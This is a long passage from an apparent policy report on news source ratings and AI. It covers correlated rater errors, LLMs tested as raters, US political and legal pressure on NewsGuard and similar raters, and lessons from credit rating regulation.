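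New source raters have no index rules to overcome, but they have trouble proving that their ratings are accurate because there is nothing like a record of defaults to check them against. The easiest way for a new rater to win trust is to show that its scores match those of NewsGuard, the market leader. This rewards new raters for agreeing with NewsGuard even where it is wrong.

### How much a second opinion adds

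Statistics can show how much shared mistakes reduce the value of extra raters. Suppose each rater's score is an outlet's true reliability plus an error that is zero on average. The error has variance s², which is the average of its square, and the errors of any two raters have correlation r. If a developer averages the scores of k raters, the variance of the error in the average is:

s²[1 + (k − 1)r]/k

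The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the k errors, which contains s² once for each rater and rs² once for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of raters. The developer divides the sum by k, which divides its variance by k².

With five raters, the variance falls to 0.20s² if their errors are independent (r = 0), but only to 0.84s² if r = 0.8. The square root of the variance gives the typical size of an error in points. If one rater is typically wrong by 10 points, averaging has these effects:

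| Number of raters | Typical error if r = 0 | Typical error if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

Two raters with independent errors are better than a hundred whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. A developer should therefore care more about how a second vendor reaches its judgments than about how many vendors it can hire. If the developer already uses NewsGuard, a company that copied NewsGuard's manual would add little, while a team that checked random articles without seeing the outlets' names might add a lot.

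Unfortunately, nobody can calculate r from the ratings alone, because shared mistakes also make vendors agree. If true reliability varies between outlets with variance T and is unrelated to the errors, the correlation between two vendors' scores is:

(T + rs²)/(T + s²)

A correlation of 0.75 between two vendors' scores could mean that T is three times s² and the vendors' errors are independent, or that T equals s² and the errors have a correlation r of 0.5. Adding a second vendor halves the error variance in the first case but cuts it by only a quarter in the second. To determine which case applies, someone would have to check a sample of articles independently.

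Shared mistakes matter even if nobody averages the judgments. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan model two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can use its own assessor or a slightly more accurate algorithm available to both. They show that each firm may do better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together may hire worse people than if both had used their own assessors. When both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second takes the next name on the same list, whereas its own assessor would give it a fresh judgment of the remaining applicants.

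Source ratings differ from hiring because two chatbots can use the same newspaper, while two firms can't hire the same person. But licensing the best vendor can still make sense for each developer and be bad for the public if they all do it. Suppose the best vendor wrongly excludes 5% of good outlets. If five chatbots use it, all five exclude those outlets. If they instead use five equally accurate vendors with independent errors, the chance that all five exclude a given good outlet is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. Each chatbot still wrongly excludes 5% of good outlets, so someone who uses only one is no better off. But people who use the other chatbots can find the outlets it misses, and may notice the mistake.

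### Whether AI models can be independent raters

AI models could rate far more outlets than human analysts can, at very little cost. Loru and colleagues tested three models from 2024: Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They started with 7,715 English-language news sites, half of which NewsGuard considered reliable, and kept the 2,302 that were still active and had enough text on their homepages. They gave each model the homepage text and asked whether the site was reliable, without defining "reliable".

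The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it considered unreliable. They agreed less often on the sites it considered reliable, and GPT-4o mini called a third of these unreliable. For the 977 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated, the models matched more than 90% of its high and low credibility ratings. They disagreed with one another about the sites it rated in between. GPT-4o mini called 75% of these unreliable and Llama 66%, while Gemini split them roughly in half.

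This doesn't show that the models had memorised the vendors' ratings. The models picked out phrases such as "deep state" and "natural cures" from unreliable sites' homepages, and a human reader would find these suspicious too. Homepages also give little information about whether an outlet corrects its errors or who finances it, which may explain some of the disagreement with NewsGuard.

Among sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, all three models called right-leaning ones unreliable much more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. If NewsGuard was right about these sites, the models shared a mistake, and averaging their ratings wouldn't remove it. If NewsGuard is too harsh on the right, as its critics say, the models are even harsher, and adding their ratings to NewsGuard's would make the result worse. The models would correct NewsGuard only if it were too lenient towards right-leaning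 sites.

A broader test also suggests that models share mistakes. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (2025), Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer compared nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with human experts' ratings. Asking several models is therefore much less useful than asking the same number of independent experts. Larger models more often declined to rate an outlet because they knew too little about it. That is better than guessing, but it leaves obscure sites with no rating if vendors haven't rated them either.

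Current models are more capable and can search for an outlet's owner or its corrections page. They can also find the vendors' own verdicts, as Grok did when The Daily Wire asked it about the outlet. Researchers could test for copying by asking models about outlets whose scores a vendor later withdrew as mistaken. A model that repeats the withdrawn verdict without finding other evidence for it has probably copied it. A public list of corrected scores would also help with this test.

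Vendors' own use of AI could make the problem worse. Ad Fontes already has models that score articles automatically. If a vendor's model learns from text that discusses NewsGuard's ratings, and a developer then uses that vendor's ratings to check NewsGuard's, the two will partly agree because one copied the other. For now, models seem more useful for finding articles that a human analyst should read than for providing an additional rating.

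### Ways to get more independent judgments

The most direct remedy is to combine ratings from several vendors, but the result can depend on how the developer combines them. Raters gave Common Dreams scores of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.03. The average is 0.46, which would exclude the site under a cut-off of 0.60. The median, or middle score, is 0.60, which would just let it in. The median protects an outlet from one rater's mistake, but it also ignores a lone rater that has noticed something the others missed. When scores are this far apart, the developer would do better to have someone look at the site.

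A developer could also require two vendors to reject a site before excluding it. If each wrongly rejects 5% of good sites and their errors are independent, the developer wrongly excludes only 0.25% of good sites. But more bad sites get through. If each vendor catches 90% of bad sites, the developer excludes only 81% of them. This trade seems reasonable for pretraining, where a mistake is hard to reverse, but less so for a chatbot that answers medical questions from a handful of pages.

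Combining vendors' ratings works best for famous outlets, because several vendors have rated them. A second opinion would be most useful for small local sites, but these may have only one rating or none. Licences are another obstacle, as Lin and colleagues found with NewsGuard.

Open methods and data let outsiders rerun a rating and change the parts they distrust. Burdisso and colleagues published software and data for rating news sites by the links between them. They used 103 million articles to map the links among about 17,000 English-language sites, then labelled some sites as reliable (+1) or unreliable (−1) and let these values spread through the links. In one version, a site's score rises when reliable sites link to it and falls when it links to unreliable ones. Their estimates correlated at 0.80 with journalists' scores.

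This is impressive for a method that doesn't need to read the articles, but links can be misleading. A fact-checking site that sends a fifth of its links to known hoax sites would lose 0.2 points in the first round of the calculation, even if it was debunking them. The method also needs initial labels, and if they come from NewsGuard, its mistakes will spread to the sites linked with each one it misjudged. With open software, critics can at least start from different labels and see which scores change, which they can't do with Ad Fontes's secret formula.

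Politically mixed crowds are a more promising source of independent judgments. In *Fighting Misinformation on Social Media Using Crowdsourced Judgments of News Source Quality* (2019), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how far to trust mainstream outlets, but both trusted them much more than hyperpartisan or fake-news sites. When the researchers weighted the two parties equally, the crowd's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

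Part of the crowd's success came from people distrusting sites they had never heard of. The ratings became much less accurate when the researchers counted only those from people who knew the site. This distrust works well against a new hoax site, but it would also lower the rating of an honest new local newspaper. Crowds could be more useful for checking whether a vendor is biased against well-known partisan outlets than for rating thousands of small ones. Their ratings would also need protection from organised campaigns, since an outlet could ask its readers to vote.

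The last option is to let users choose their own rater. A chatbot could offer several vendors' ratings for its searches, or none, and show which one it applied to an answer. Competition would then depend less on what a few large developers want. However, most people would probably keep the default, which the developer would choose. Others would pick a rater that shares their politics, which adds variety between users without making any one person's answers more accurate. User choice also can't change what a model learned in pretraining, so a developer that wants to offer it should avoid using any single vendor's scores to drop text from the pretraining data.

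## Political disputes over source ratings

Outlets with low scores have complained about source raters for years. In the United States, federal policy now reflects their complaints. Since late 2024, Republican officials have pressured NewsGuard, the advertising companies that buy its ratings and, most recently, AI developers.

### What critics and raters argue

The critics' best argument is that low ratings can cut an outlet's advertising income, whether or not the ratings are biased. Advertising agencies use software to buy space on thousands of sites at once. If an agency blocks every site below a certain score, a low-rated outlet loses all of that agency's advertisements. The advertisers have probably never looked at the outlet, and its publisher may not learn why its income fell. UnHerd, a British opinion site, reported in 2024 that it earned between 2% and 6% of the normal advertising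 revenue for its audience while the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) had it on an exclusion list. GDI objected to what some UnHerd writers said about transgender issues, which is closer to a political disagreement than to a dispute about false news.

Critics also object to raters taking government money. Besides NewsGuard's contract with the Pentagon, both NewsGuard and GDI received funds from the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda. The Constitution forbids officials to blacklist a newspaper for its views, and critics say officials shouldn't achieve the same result by funding a company that keeps a blacklist. The principle is sound, but NewsGuard says its government work concerned foreign disinformation, and nobody has shown that an official chose an American outlet's score.

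The raters reply that a score is an opinion, which customers are free to ignore. An advertiser has its own right not to pay for space beside articles it dislikes, and it doesn't lose that right by asking for advice. In its complaint against the FTC, NewsGuard argues that the agency's actions would be unconstitutional even if the ratings were biased against conservatives. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said it is not the government's job to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". On this view, a biased rater has the same right to publish as a biased newspaper, so evidence of bias matters to customers but doesn't settle the legal case.

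The raters have the better legal argument, but only their customers are "free to ignore" the ratings. A rated outlet can't ignore a score that its advertisers use, and a chatbot's users can't ignore one they don't know about. This is a good reason to make developers disclose their use of ratings, but a much weaker reason to let officials decide which ratings a company may buy.

The critics have a narrower argument under antitrust law. A company can choose on its own not to advertise on a site, but competitors generally can't agree to boycott it. In March 2026, FTC chairman Ferguson wrote in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the commission was investigating whether advertisers and ad agencies had used shared lists of unsuitable sites to coordinate boycotts.

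A shared list is weak evidence of a boycott on its own. If ten advertising agencies separately buy the same ratings, they will avoid the same outlets without communicating. Investigators need evidence of an agreement, such as messages between the agencies. Ferguson cites a congressional staff report on documents in which an advertising body recommended that its members work with organisations such as GDI and NewsGuard. That recommendation suggests more than coincidence, but it is far from an agreement to boycott any outlet.

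### Carr's letter and the pressure on Microsoft

On 13 November 2024, a week after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Brendan Carr wrote to the chief executives of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. He was then a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, and he became its chairman in January 2025. He called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel" and asked the companies which of their products used its ratings. He also reminded them that federal law protects their decisions to remove content only if they act in good faith.

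Carr had addressed the letter to NewsGuard's actual and potential customers, not to NewsGuard itself. These companies had far more to lose from a dispute with the FCC than from doing without source ratings. NewsGuard replied publicly that his claims were false, but a company that kept using its data still risked such a dispute.

Congress had already been investigating NewsGuard. Newsmax, which has a low NewsGuard score and competes for advertising with higher-rated conservative outlets, had lobbied for an inquiry. The House Oversight Committee opened one, and in September 2024 the House Small Business Committee published a staff report accusing NewsGuard of bias. NewsGuard says the Oversight Committee's inquiry and a later one by the Judiciary Committee stalled after it gave investigators evidence that its ratings were apolitical.

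Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, got a quicker result by writing to Microsoft, a NewsGuard customer. In February 2025 his committee announced that Microsoft had disavowed support for a NewsGuard media literacy programme. Microsoft also didn't renew its licence for NewsGuard's ratings. No public evidence shows that political pressure caused that decision, and Microsoft may have had commercial reasons, since Bing already has its own system for scoring websites.

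### The FTC's demand for NewsGuard's records

On 20 May 2025, the FTC issued NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Its 31 requests went back to the company's founding in 2018 and covered ratings, methods, finances, customers and communications. NewsGuard says they also covered its reporters' notes. The company handed over 41,183 pages. It says its legal costs approached 30% of its revenue from advertising clients.

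In January 2026, FTC staff narrowed the outstanding requests to five, one of which asked about the business customers for NewsGuard's ratings. Antitrust investigators do often need to know a company's customers, as the FTC says, but Carr's letter gave NewsGuard reason to fear that officials would pressure those customers next. NewsGuard asked the FTC to cancel the demand, calling it retaliation for its journalism.

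Ferguson rejected the request. He pointed out that the FTC had 17 demands outstanding in the same investigation, including demands to advertising agencies and trade associations that don't rate news. A similar demand to GDI contained 29 requests, so NewsGuard's wasn't unusually broad. He also argued that the demand hadn't silenced NewsGuard, which had not claimed to have changed anything it published in nine months, and that nobody could punish it for refusing unless a court first ordered it to comply.

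These reasonable points suggest that the FTC was running a real investigation, but they don't rule out retaliation, because an agency can include a speaker it dislikes in a broad inquiry. In November 2024, as an FTC commissioner, Ferguson had publicly accused NewsGuard and GDI of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. He called this a statement of enforcement priorities. But he was judging a complaint that relied heavily on his own words, so the decision is better read as the FTC's defence than as an independent finding.

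### How the Omnicom order came to cover NewsGuard

While NewsGuard was answering the demand, the FTC was reviewing a merger between two of the world's largest advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic. The agency reasoned that a more concentrated industry could more easily organise boycotts. On 23 June 2025 it proposed to allow the merger if the new company didn't direct advertising based on publishers' "political or ideological viewpoints".

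Newsmax complained that Omnicom could still use NewsGuard under this wording. Newsmax was probably right, because NewsGuard says it judges journalistic practices, not politics. Newsmax asked the FTC to extend the condition to "biased rating organizations, fact checkers, and other third parties". The Conservative Political Action Conference's foundation and an allied media group made a similar request.

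The final order, issued on 26 September, defined political or ideological viewpoints much more broadly, to include opinions on the "veracity of news reporting" and on whether a publisher follows journalistic standards. This definition plainly covers NewsGuard's criteria on false content, corrections and responsible reporting. A judgment that a website published an invented story therefore counts as political, whatever the story was about.

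NewsGuard's complaint says the only public comments asking for this change came from Newsmax and groups it funds. Ferguson also cites a supportive comment from GB News, a British television channel. He adds that the order doesn't name NewsGuard and applies to other raters. But his statement in June had singled out NewsGuard as an organisation using advertising for political ends, and the changed order did what Newsmax had asked.

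The order also goes further than it needs to if the problem is collusion. The FTC could have forbidden Omnicom only to coordinate with rival agencies, but the condition covers Omnicom's agreements with a rater even if no competitor is involved.

NewsGuard says one long-standing client then declined to renew its contract, citing "recent developments" that called for "a more cautious approach". The client did a lot of business with Omnicom and Interpublic, but its message suggests that the order affected companies that weren't bound by it.

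### NewsGuard's suit and the April 2026 settlement

NewsGuard sued the FTC and Ferguson on 6 February 2026. It asked the federal court in Washington, D.C., to stop the agency from enforcing either the demand for records or the Omnicom condition.

On 16 April, the FTC withdrew the demand. It told the court it no longer needed the records because it had settled with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The settlement bars the groups from directing advertisers' money according to judgments about truthfulness or journalistic standards unless an advertiser explicitly asks them to. The FTC called the terms "materially identical" to Omnicom's.

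The settlement restricted one of NewsGuard's own backers, since Publicis had led the investors who funded its launch. The exception for advertisers' requests lets a determined advertiser still use the ratings. But many advertisers leave these decisions to their agency, which can no longer make source ratings its standard practice. A ratings vendor must now persuade advertisers one by one instead of selling its data to a few large agency groups.

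NewsGuard told the court that the FTC had made things worse by withdrawing its demand for documents and restricting more of NewsGuard's customers instead. Judge Dabney Friedrich still denied a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a case is decided. To get one, a company must usually show that it would otherwise suffer harm that a court couldn't repair later, and NewsGuard's lawyer said Friedrich found that it hadn't shown this. Courthouse News' *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation* reported that she also doubted whether the demand was an enforcement action that NewsGuard could challenge. She did not rule that the FTC had acted lawfully, and she left NewsGuard free to request an injunction again.

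NewsGuard appealed, and in June it argued that the investigation restricted its speech by imposing a financial burden (MLex, *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe*, 2026). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case on 6 October 2026. The judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on what harm the investigation and the Omnicom order had caused (Law360, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). No ruling had appeared by early December.

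The judges' question is difficult for NewsGuard. It is still publishing, and has even launched a chatbot, so it can't easily claim that the FTC has silenced it. Lost contracts are easier to prove, but courts often treat lost revenue as something they can address at the end of a case, and a small company may not be able to wait that long.

### Media Matters and the Global Disinformation Index

Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, did better in court. In November 2023 it reported that major brands' ads had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. Several companies paused their advertising, and Musk sued. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri then demanded the group's records, and judges blocked both demands.

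The FTC sent Media Matters a demand in May 2025, as part of the same investigation as NewsGuard's. On 15 August, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked it and called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". In October, the D.C. Circuit (2025) voted two to one against suspending her order during the FTC's appeal. The majority said the FTC hadn't identified the law that Media Matters might have broken, but that it could still show later that it would have sent the demand anyway.

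The appeal went badly for the FTC at another stage too. Dreid (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe* that a panel "tore into" the agency's lawyer on 13 April. Three days later, the FTC withdrew this demand and NewsGuard's, giving the same reason for both. The timing suggests that it also wanted to avoid losing the appeal, as Media Matters alleged. The two sides ended the case in May, after the FTC agreed never to send the group a substantially similar demand, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025).

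Media Matters had an advantage over NewsGuard because it could point to a specific article as the reason for the retaliation. A rater publishes thousands of scores over many years, so it has more trouble linking an official's action to one of them. Winning didn't restore what Media Matters had lost, including the staff it laid off in 2024, partly because of the cost of fighting Musk.

GDI sued over the FTC's demand in November 2025. The FTC argued that GDI was not acting as a journalist when it licensed its exclusion list to paying clients under private agreements, and it made a similar argument about NewsGuard's ratings. The argument matters for AI because a vendor that supplies scores privately to a developer looks even less like a publisher. A vendor that also publishes its scores and reasons probably has a stronger claim to protection. The FTC withdrew its demand to GDI in April 2026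 as well.

By then, the US government had also acted against one of GDI's founders. In December 2025, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans it accused of promoting censorship of Americans. They included Clare Melford, GDI's British co-founder, and Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had helped create the EU's rules for online platforms. GDI called the ban an attack on free speech. Melford could keep running the organisation from London, but a rater whose leader can't visit the United States will find it harder to work with American advertisers and AI companies.

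### Why pressure on customers works

Officials can target the rater, the companies that buy its ratings, or the AI developer whose model uses them. The rater has the most reason to fight because its business is at stake, and its customers usually have little reason to join the fight.

Suppose source ratings are worth $2 million a year to an AI developer. If using them creates a 1% chance of an investigation that would cost $300 million in legal fees and delayed deals, the expected cost is $3 million, and the developer is better off without them. This is true even if the developer is sure it would eventually win in court. An advertising group waiting for merger approval has even more to lose from a delay.

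The law forbids some of this pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials can't coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. The gun-rights group had alleged that a New York regulator pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. NewsGuard's complaint about the Omnicom order closely resembles the group's.

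But a rater must first prove that officials threatened its customers and didn't just criticise the rater itself. A customer that quietly lets a contract expire provides no such proof, and one that has accepted a settlement has promised not to resist. Winning in court may not bring either of them back. If the D.C. Circuit blocked the Omnicom condition, Omnicom could use NewsGuard again but wouldn't have to, and the settlement with Dentsu, WPP and Publicis would still stand unless it was changed separately.

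The FTC said it withdrew its demands because the settlement with the advertising groups had "resolved the issues" concerning NewsGuard, although NewsGuard was not a party to the settlement and the FTC had never proved that the company broke the law.

Pressure on customers can also make source ratings less transparent. A developer that drops a well-known vendor still needs to rank websites, and it may build a private system to do so. Critics can read NewsGuard's labels and dispute them, as the Washington Free Beacon did, but they may not be able to see a developer's private ratings.

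### The FTC's proposal on AI accuracy

The FTC's latest proposal would pressure AI developers directly. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the agency to explain how consumer protection law applies when states require developers to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC published the proposal in response on 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

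The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. It argues that AI companies lead people to expect accurate and objective answers, so a company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal may deceive them. According to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy (2026), the agency is concerned about steering driven by ideological aims, political or public pressure, or fear of liability under state law. The statement's main target is a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, which the FTC suggests federal law may override.

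A company could avoid the problem by clearly telling users what its system aims to do, but burying this in its terms of service would not be enough. Ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology would generally not count as deception.

None of the examples in Covington's summary involves source ratings. A developer that filters web pages by reliability would argue that it is pursuing accuracy, which the FTC says users expect. On a natural reading of the proposal, that argument should succeed.

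The Omnicom order makes this defence less secure. In that order, the FTC treated judgments about truthfulness and journalistic standards as political or ideological viewpoints. If it used the same definition for AI, a filter based on NewsGuard's scores would look like hidden ideological steering. The FTC also warned Apple in February 2026 that the selection of articles in Apple News could deceive users, according to *Public Comment re* (Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño, 2026), a submission from the libertarian Cato Institute.

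The risk would differ between retrieval and training. A developer can disclose a retrieval filter beside each answer, for example by saying it searched only sites above a certain score, but could disclose a pretraining filter only in a general notice. NewsGuard's own chatbot should be fairly safe, because the company advertises its use of the ratings. The FTC might not need to show that the filter changed any particular answer, since its theory concerns what the developer designed the system to do. A vendor contract or an internal email about the filter could serve as evidence.

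The proposal could therefore discourage developers from trying to improve their sources. A developer that uses ratings to remove propaganda from its training text has made a deliberate choice that the FTC can question, whereas one that does nothing can blame the limits of the technology when its chatbot repeats the propaganda. Lists of foreign influence operations are probably the politically safest ratings to use, because both American parties dislike such operations. NewsGuard says that AI companies license only that part of its data. Political safety may be one reason, though the companies also have good reason to tackle foreign propaganda first.

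The proposal's rule on political pressure could even work against the FTC's allies. A developer that dropped accurate ratings to please officials without saying so would also have changed its answers for a reason users didn't expect.

### Objections to the proposal

Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), argue that no neutral model exists, because developers have to choose what a model reads and which answers to reward. They say the FTC wrongly assumes that developers start with a neutral model and distort it. The groups accept that individual facts can be right or wrong, but say the agency still has no way to measure the accuracy of a whole model's behaviour. They also say that the First Amendment protects developers' choices, that the FTC can't override state laws with a policy statement, and that a rule this vague invites informal threats.

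Inserra and his Cato colleagues share the FTC's dislike of Colorado's law but also object to the proposal. They call a developer's choice of sources an editorial decision. They argue that a slogan like "truth-seeking" is too vague to test, unlike the checkable claims in past deception cases, such as a promise of no hidden fees. The FTC's reasoning, they say, would let it punish the *New York Times* for failing to live up to its motto, "All the News That's Fit to Print". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations also asked the agency to withdraw the proposal.

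The FTC's strongest reply is that it is asking for honesty, not particular answers. If a developer told customers that it used no outlet ratings while secretly filtering by them, it would be misrepresenting its product, and the FTC could reasonably act. The agency's case is much weaker when a developer has promised only that its chatbot will be helpful or accurate. The FTC would then have to decide which sources an accurate chatbot should use, and its judgment would be at least as open to dispute as NewsGuard's.

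Public comments closed on 31 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), and the FTC had not announced a final version by early December. Even a final version would have limited legal force. The law firm BCLP notes in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) that a policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance. The FTC would still have to prove deception in each case, but a cautious developer might change its practices long before the FTC proved a case.

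### Political pressure on credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies have faced accusations of political bias too, mostly when they downgrade governments. On 5 August 2011, S&P cut the United States from AAA to AA+ after a long fight in Congress over the debt limit. The Treasury pointed out that S&P had made a $2 trillion error in its budget projections. S&P corrected the figure but kept the downgrade, saying it was mainly worried about American politics.

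In February 2013, the Justice Department sued S&P for $5 billion over its mortgage ratings from before the financial crisis. S&P called the suit retaliation for its downgrade of the United States. Harold McGraw, the chairman of its parent company, said in a court filing that Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner had phoned him three days after the downgrade and warned of a response from the government. Geithner denied making any threat. Moody's, which had kept the United States at its top rating, did not face a similar suit at the time.

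The evidence for retaliation was mixed. The Justice Department had strong reasons to investigate S&P's mortgage ratings regardless of the 2011 downgrade, and it later obtained a large settlement from Moody's as well. S&P withdrew the accusation as part of its own settlement in 2015, but this isn't conclusive, because a company may withdraw a claim it still believes in order to end an expensive case. NewsGuard's case is similarly hard to judge, because a government can have a legitimate reason to investigate and also want to punish.

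European governments were even angrier during the euro crisis, when agencies downgraded Greece, Portugal and other countries that were negotiating rescue loans. Politicians accused the agencies of making the crisis worse. The European Commission considered letting regulators suspend the ratings of countries in such talks, but dropped the idea in November 2011. Investors might well have taken a suspended rating as a sign of serious trouble. Italian prosecutors put S&P and Fitch employees on trial for market manipulation over their ratings of Italy, and a court in Trani acquitted them in 2017.

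The EU eventually regulated the timing of these ratings. Since 2013, an agency that rates an EU government without being asked has had to announce its publication dates in advance. It can normally schedule no more than three dates a year, all on Fridays, and must publish after markets close and at least an hour before they reopen. If it departs from the calendar, it has to explain why. EU law also forbids public authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or with rating methods. These rules give governments some protection from sudden market panic without letting them choose their own ratings. The Omnicom order, by contrast, leaves NewsGuard free to publish whenever it likes but restricts who may act on its judgments.

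S&P could also withstand political anger better than a source rater can, because the rules of many funds and bond indices kept investors from dropping it when it offended the government. Advertisers and AI developers can stop using NewsGuard as soon as its ratings become a political risk.

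## Whether law and public policy should rely on ratings

Some of the rules that kept investors from dropping S&P were laws. When a law requires or forbids the use of ratings, the rater gains or loses customers regardless of how good its work is. Financial regulators spent most of a century writing credit ratings into their rules and have been trying to take them out since 2010. Governments are still deciding how to treat source ratings. The European Union encourages online platforms to offer them to users, while the US Congress has restricted their use in military advertising.

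### The regulatory license

In 1936, US bank regulators barred banks from buying "speculative" bonds, as identified in the rating agencies' manuals. Insurance, pension and securities regulators later wrote similar rules. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in 1999 that the agencies were therefore selling a "regulatory license" along with their opinions.

If a pension fund may hold only bonds with an investment-grade rating, a company needs that rating to borrow from the fund, even if the rating adds nothing to what the fund's managers could see in the company's accounts. The company will pay for the rating as long as it costs less than it saves in interest. This would explain why agencies prospered even though bond prices often fell well before a downgrade. If investors had valued ratings only for their information, an agency that was often late should have lost business.

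The argument is hard to test because a rating normally provides both information and access. Kisgen and Strahan's *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010) examines a case where only the access changed. DBRS, a Canadian agency, was already rating American companies, and investors could already read those ratings, when the SEC recognised it in February 2003. Recognition let its ratings count under US investment rules.

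Borrowing costs then moved in the direction of DBRS's ratings. A company's borrowing cost fell by 0.39 percentage points for each step by which DBRS rated it higher than the other agencies did, a saving of $1.95 million a year on $500 million of debt.

The result came mainly from DBRS ratings that were higher than the other agencies' ratings. If recognition had worked by making investors take DBRS's opinions more seriously, a lower DBRS rating should have raised a company's costs about as much as a higher one reduced them. The effect was also larger for bonds near the cutoff for investment grade, where the rules make the most difference. Both findings suggest that companies were gaining from the license.

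A license can also change the ratings themselves. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models an agency that decides how much to investigate when rules favour highly rated securities. In a simplified example, a hundred companies each want to raise $100 by selling a bond. Eighty of the bonds are good and worth $102 each to an investor, and 20 are bad and worth $95 each. The agency's fee is whatever investors will pay above $100 for a top-rated bond. It can spend 50 cents per bond to find out which are good, or give all of them the top rating without investigating.

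With no rule, investigating earns 80 × $2 − $50 = $110. If the agency rates everything highly, the average bond is worth $100.60, so it earns only $60. Now suppose a rule makes any top-rated bond worth more to a bank, for example by letting the bank hold less capital:

| Extra value of a top rating under the rule | Profit from investigating | Profit from rating everything highly |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $110 | $60 |
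| $2 | $270 | $260 |
| $3 | $350 | $360 |

Above $2.50, the agency does better by not investigating. Investors in this example know that the top rating has become meaningless, but they pay for it anyway because of the rule. In Bolton and colleagues' model, by contrast, ratings are inflated only when investors trust them.

Opp and colleagues find that a rule favouring high ratings always increases the number of highly rated securities, but can make ratings more or less accurate. Under such a rule, the agency loses more when it fails to give a good bond a high rating, and less when it gives a bad bond one. If the rule gives high ratings a large enough advantage, the second effect outweighs the first and the agency stops investigating.

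In *Ratings Reform*, John Coffee, another law professor, puts more of the blame on the issuer-pays model. The timing gives his view some support, since the rules had existed for decades before ratings of mortgage securities became so generous. But changing who pays wouldn't remove the demand for a license, because investors subject to the rules can also want generous ratings, as the evidence on Egan-Jones suggests.

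### Taking ratings out of financial rules

In Senate testimony in August 2009, the economist Lawrence White warned that stricter regulation of credit rating agencies could discourage new methods and protect the three incumbents from competitors. He blamed more than 70 years of rules that relied on ratings for making the agencies so central, and proposed withdrawing those rules. Banks could then take advice from anyone if they could justify their choices to their supervisors. When the SEC had asked investors, issuers and others in 2008 about removing ratings from its regulations, 79% of those who replied opposed it.

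In Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress gave every federal agency a year to review its regulations for references to credit ratings. Each agency then had to replace those references with its own standard of creditworthiness. In October 2010, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, published principles asking authorities to remove ratings from laws wherever possible, and asking banks and investors to do their own credit analysis. The Board was especially worried about "cliff effects", in which one downgrade forces many investors to sell at once.

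The EU chose a milder rule. Since 2013, its regulation on credit rating agencies has required financial institutions to make their own assessments rather than rely "solely or mechanistically" on ratings. The regulation also set a goal of deleting ratings from EU law by 2020 if regulators could find suitable alternatives. The European Commission reported in 2016 that nothing could yet replace them completely, and ratings were still in the law when the deadline passed.

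US regulators mostly replaced ratings with either a general standard or a formula. The regulator of national banks now treats a bond as investment grade if the borrower has adequate capacity to repay, meaning that the risk of default is low and the bank expects full and timely payment. A bank may still consult ratings, but it has to do enough analysis of its own to defend its decision. This is close to what White wanted, but it is more work for small banks. A bank with two people managing its investments may simply look up the rating and write a justification to fit it.

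For slices of loan pools, US banks can use a formula that regulators adopted in 2013. Its first step estimates how much capital the whole pool needs:

K_A = (1 − W) × K_G + 0.5 × W

K_G is the capital that the loans would require if the bank held them directly, usually 8% of their value. W is the share of loans in serious trouble, such as those at least 90 days overdue. The formula then compares K_A with the size of the lower slices, which absorb losses first.

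Suppose a top slice covers 80% of a pool, with a 20% cushion beneath it. If every borrower is paying, K_A is 8% and the bank needs only the minimum of $1.60 in capital for each $100 of the slice. If a fifth of the loans go bad, K_A rises to 16.4% and the requirement to about $6.60. The requirement rises with missed payments even if no agency has downgraded the slice, and a bank can't lower it by shopping for a better rating.

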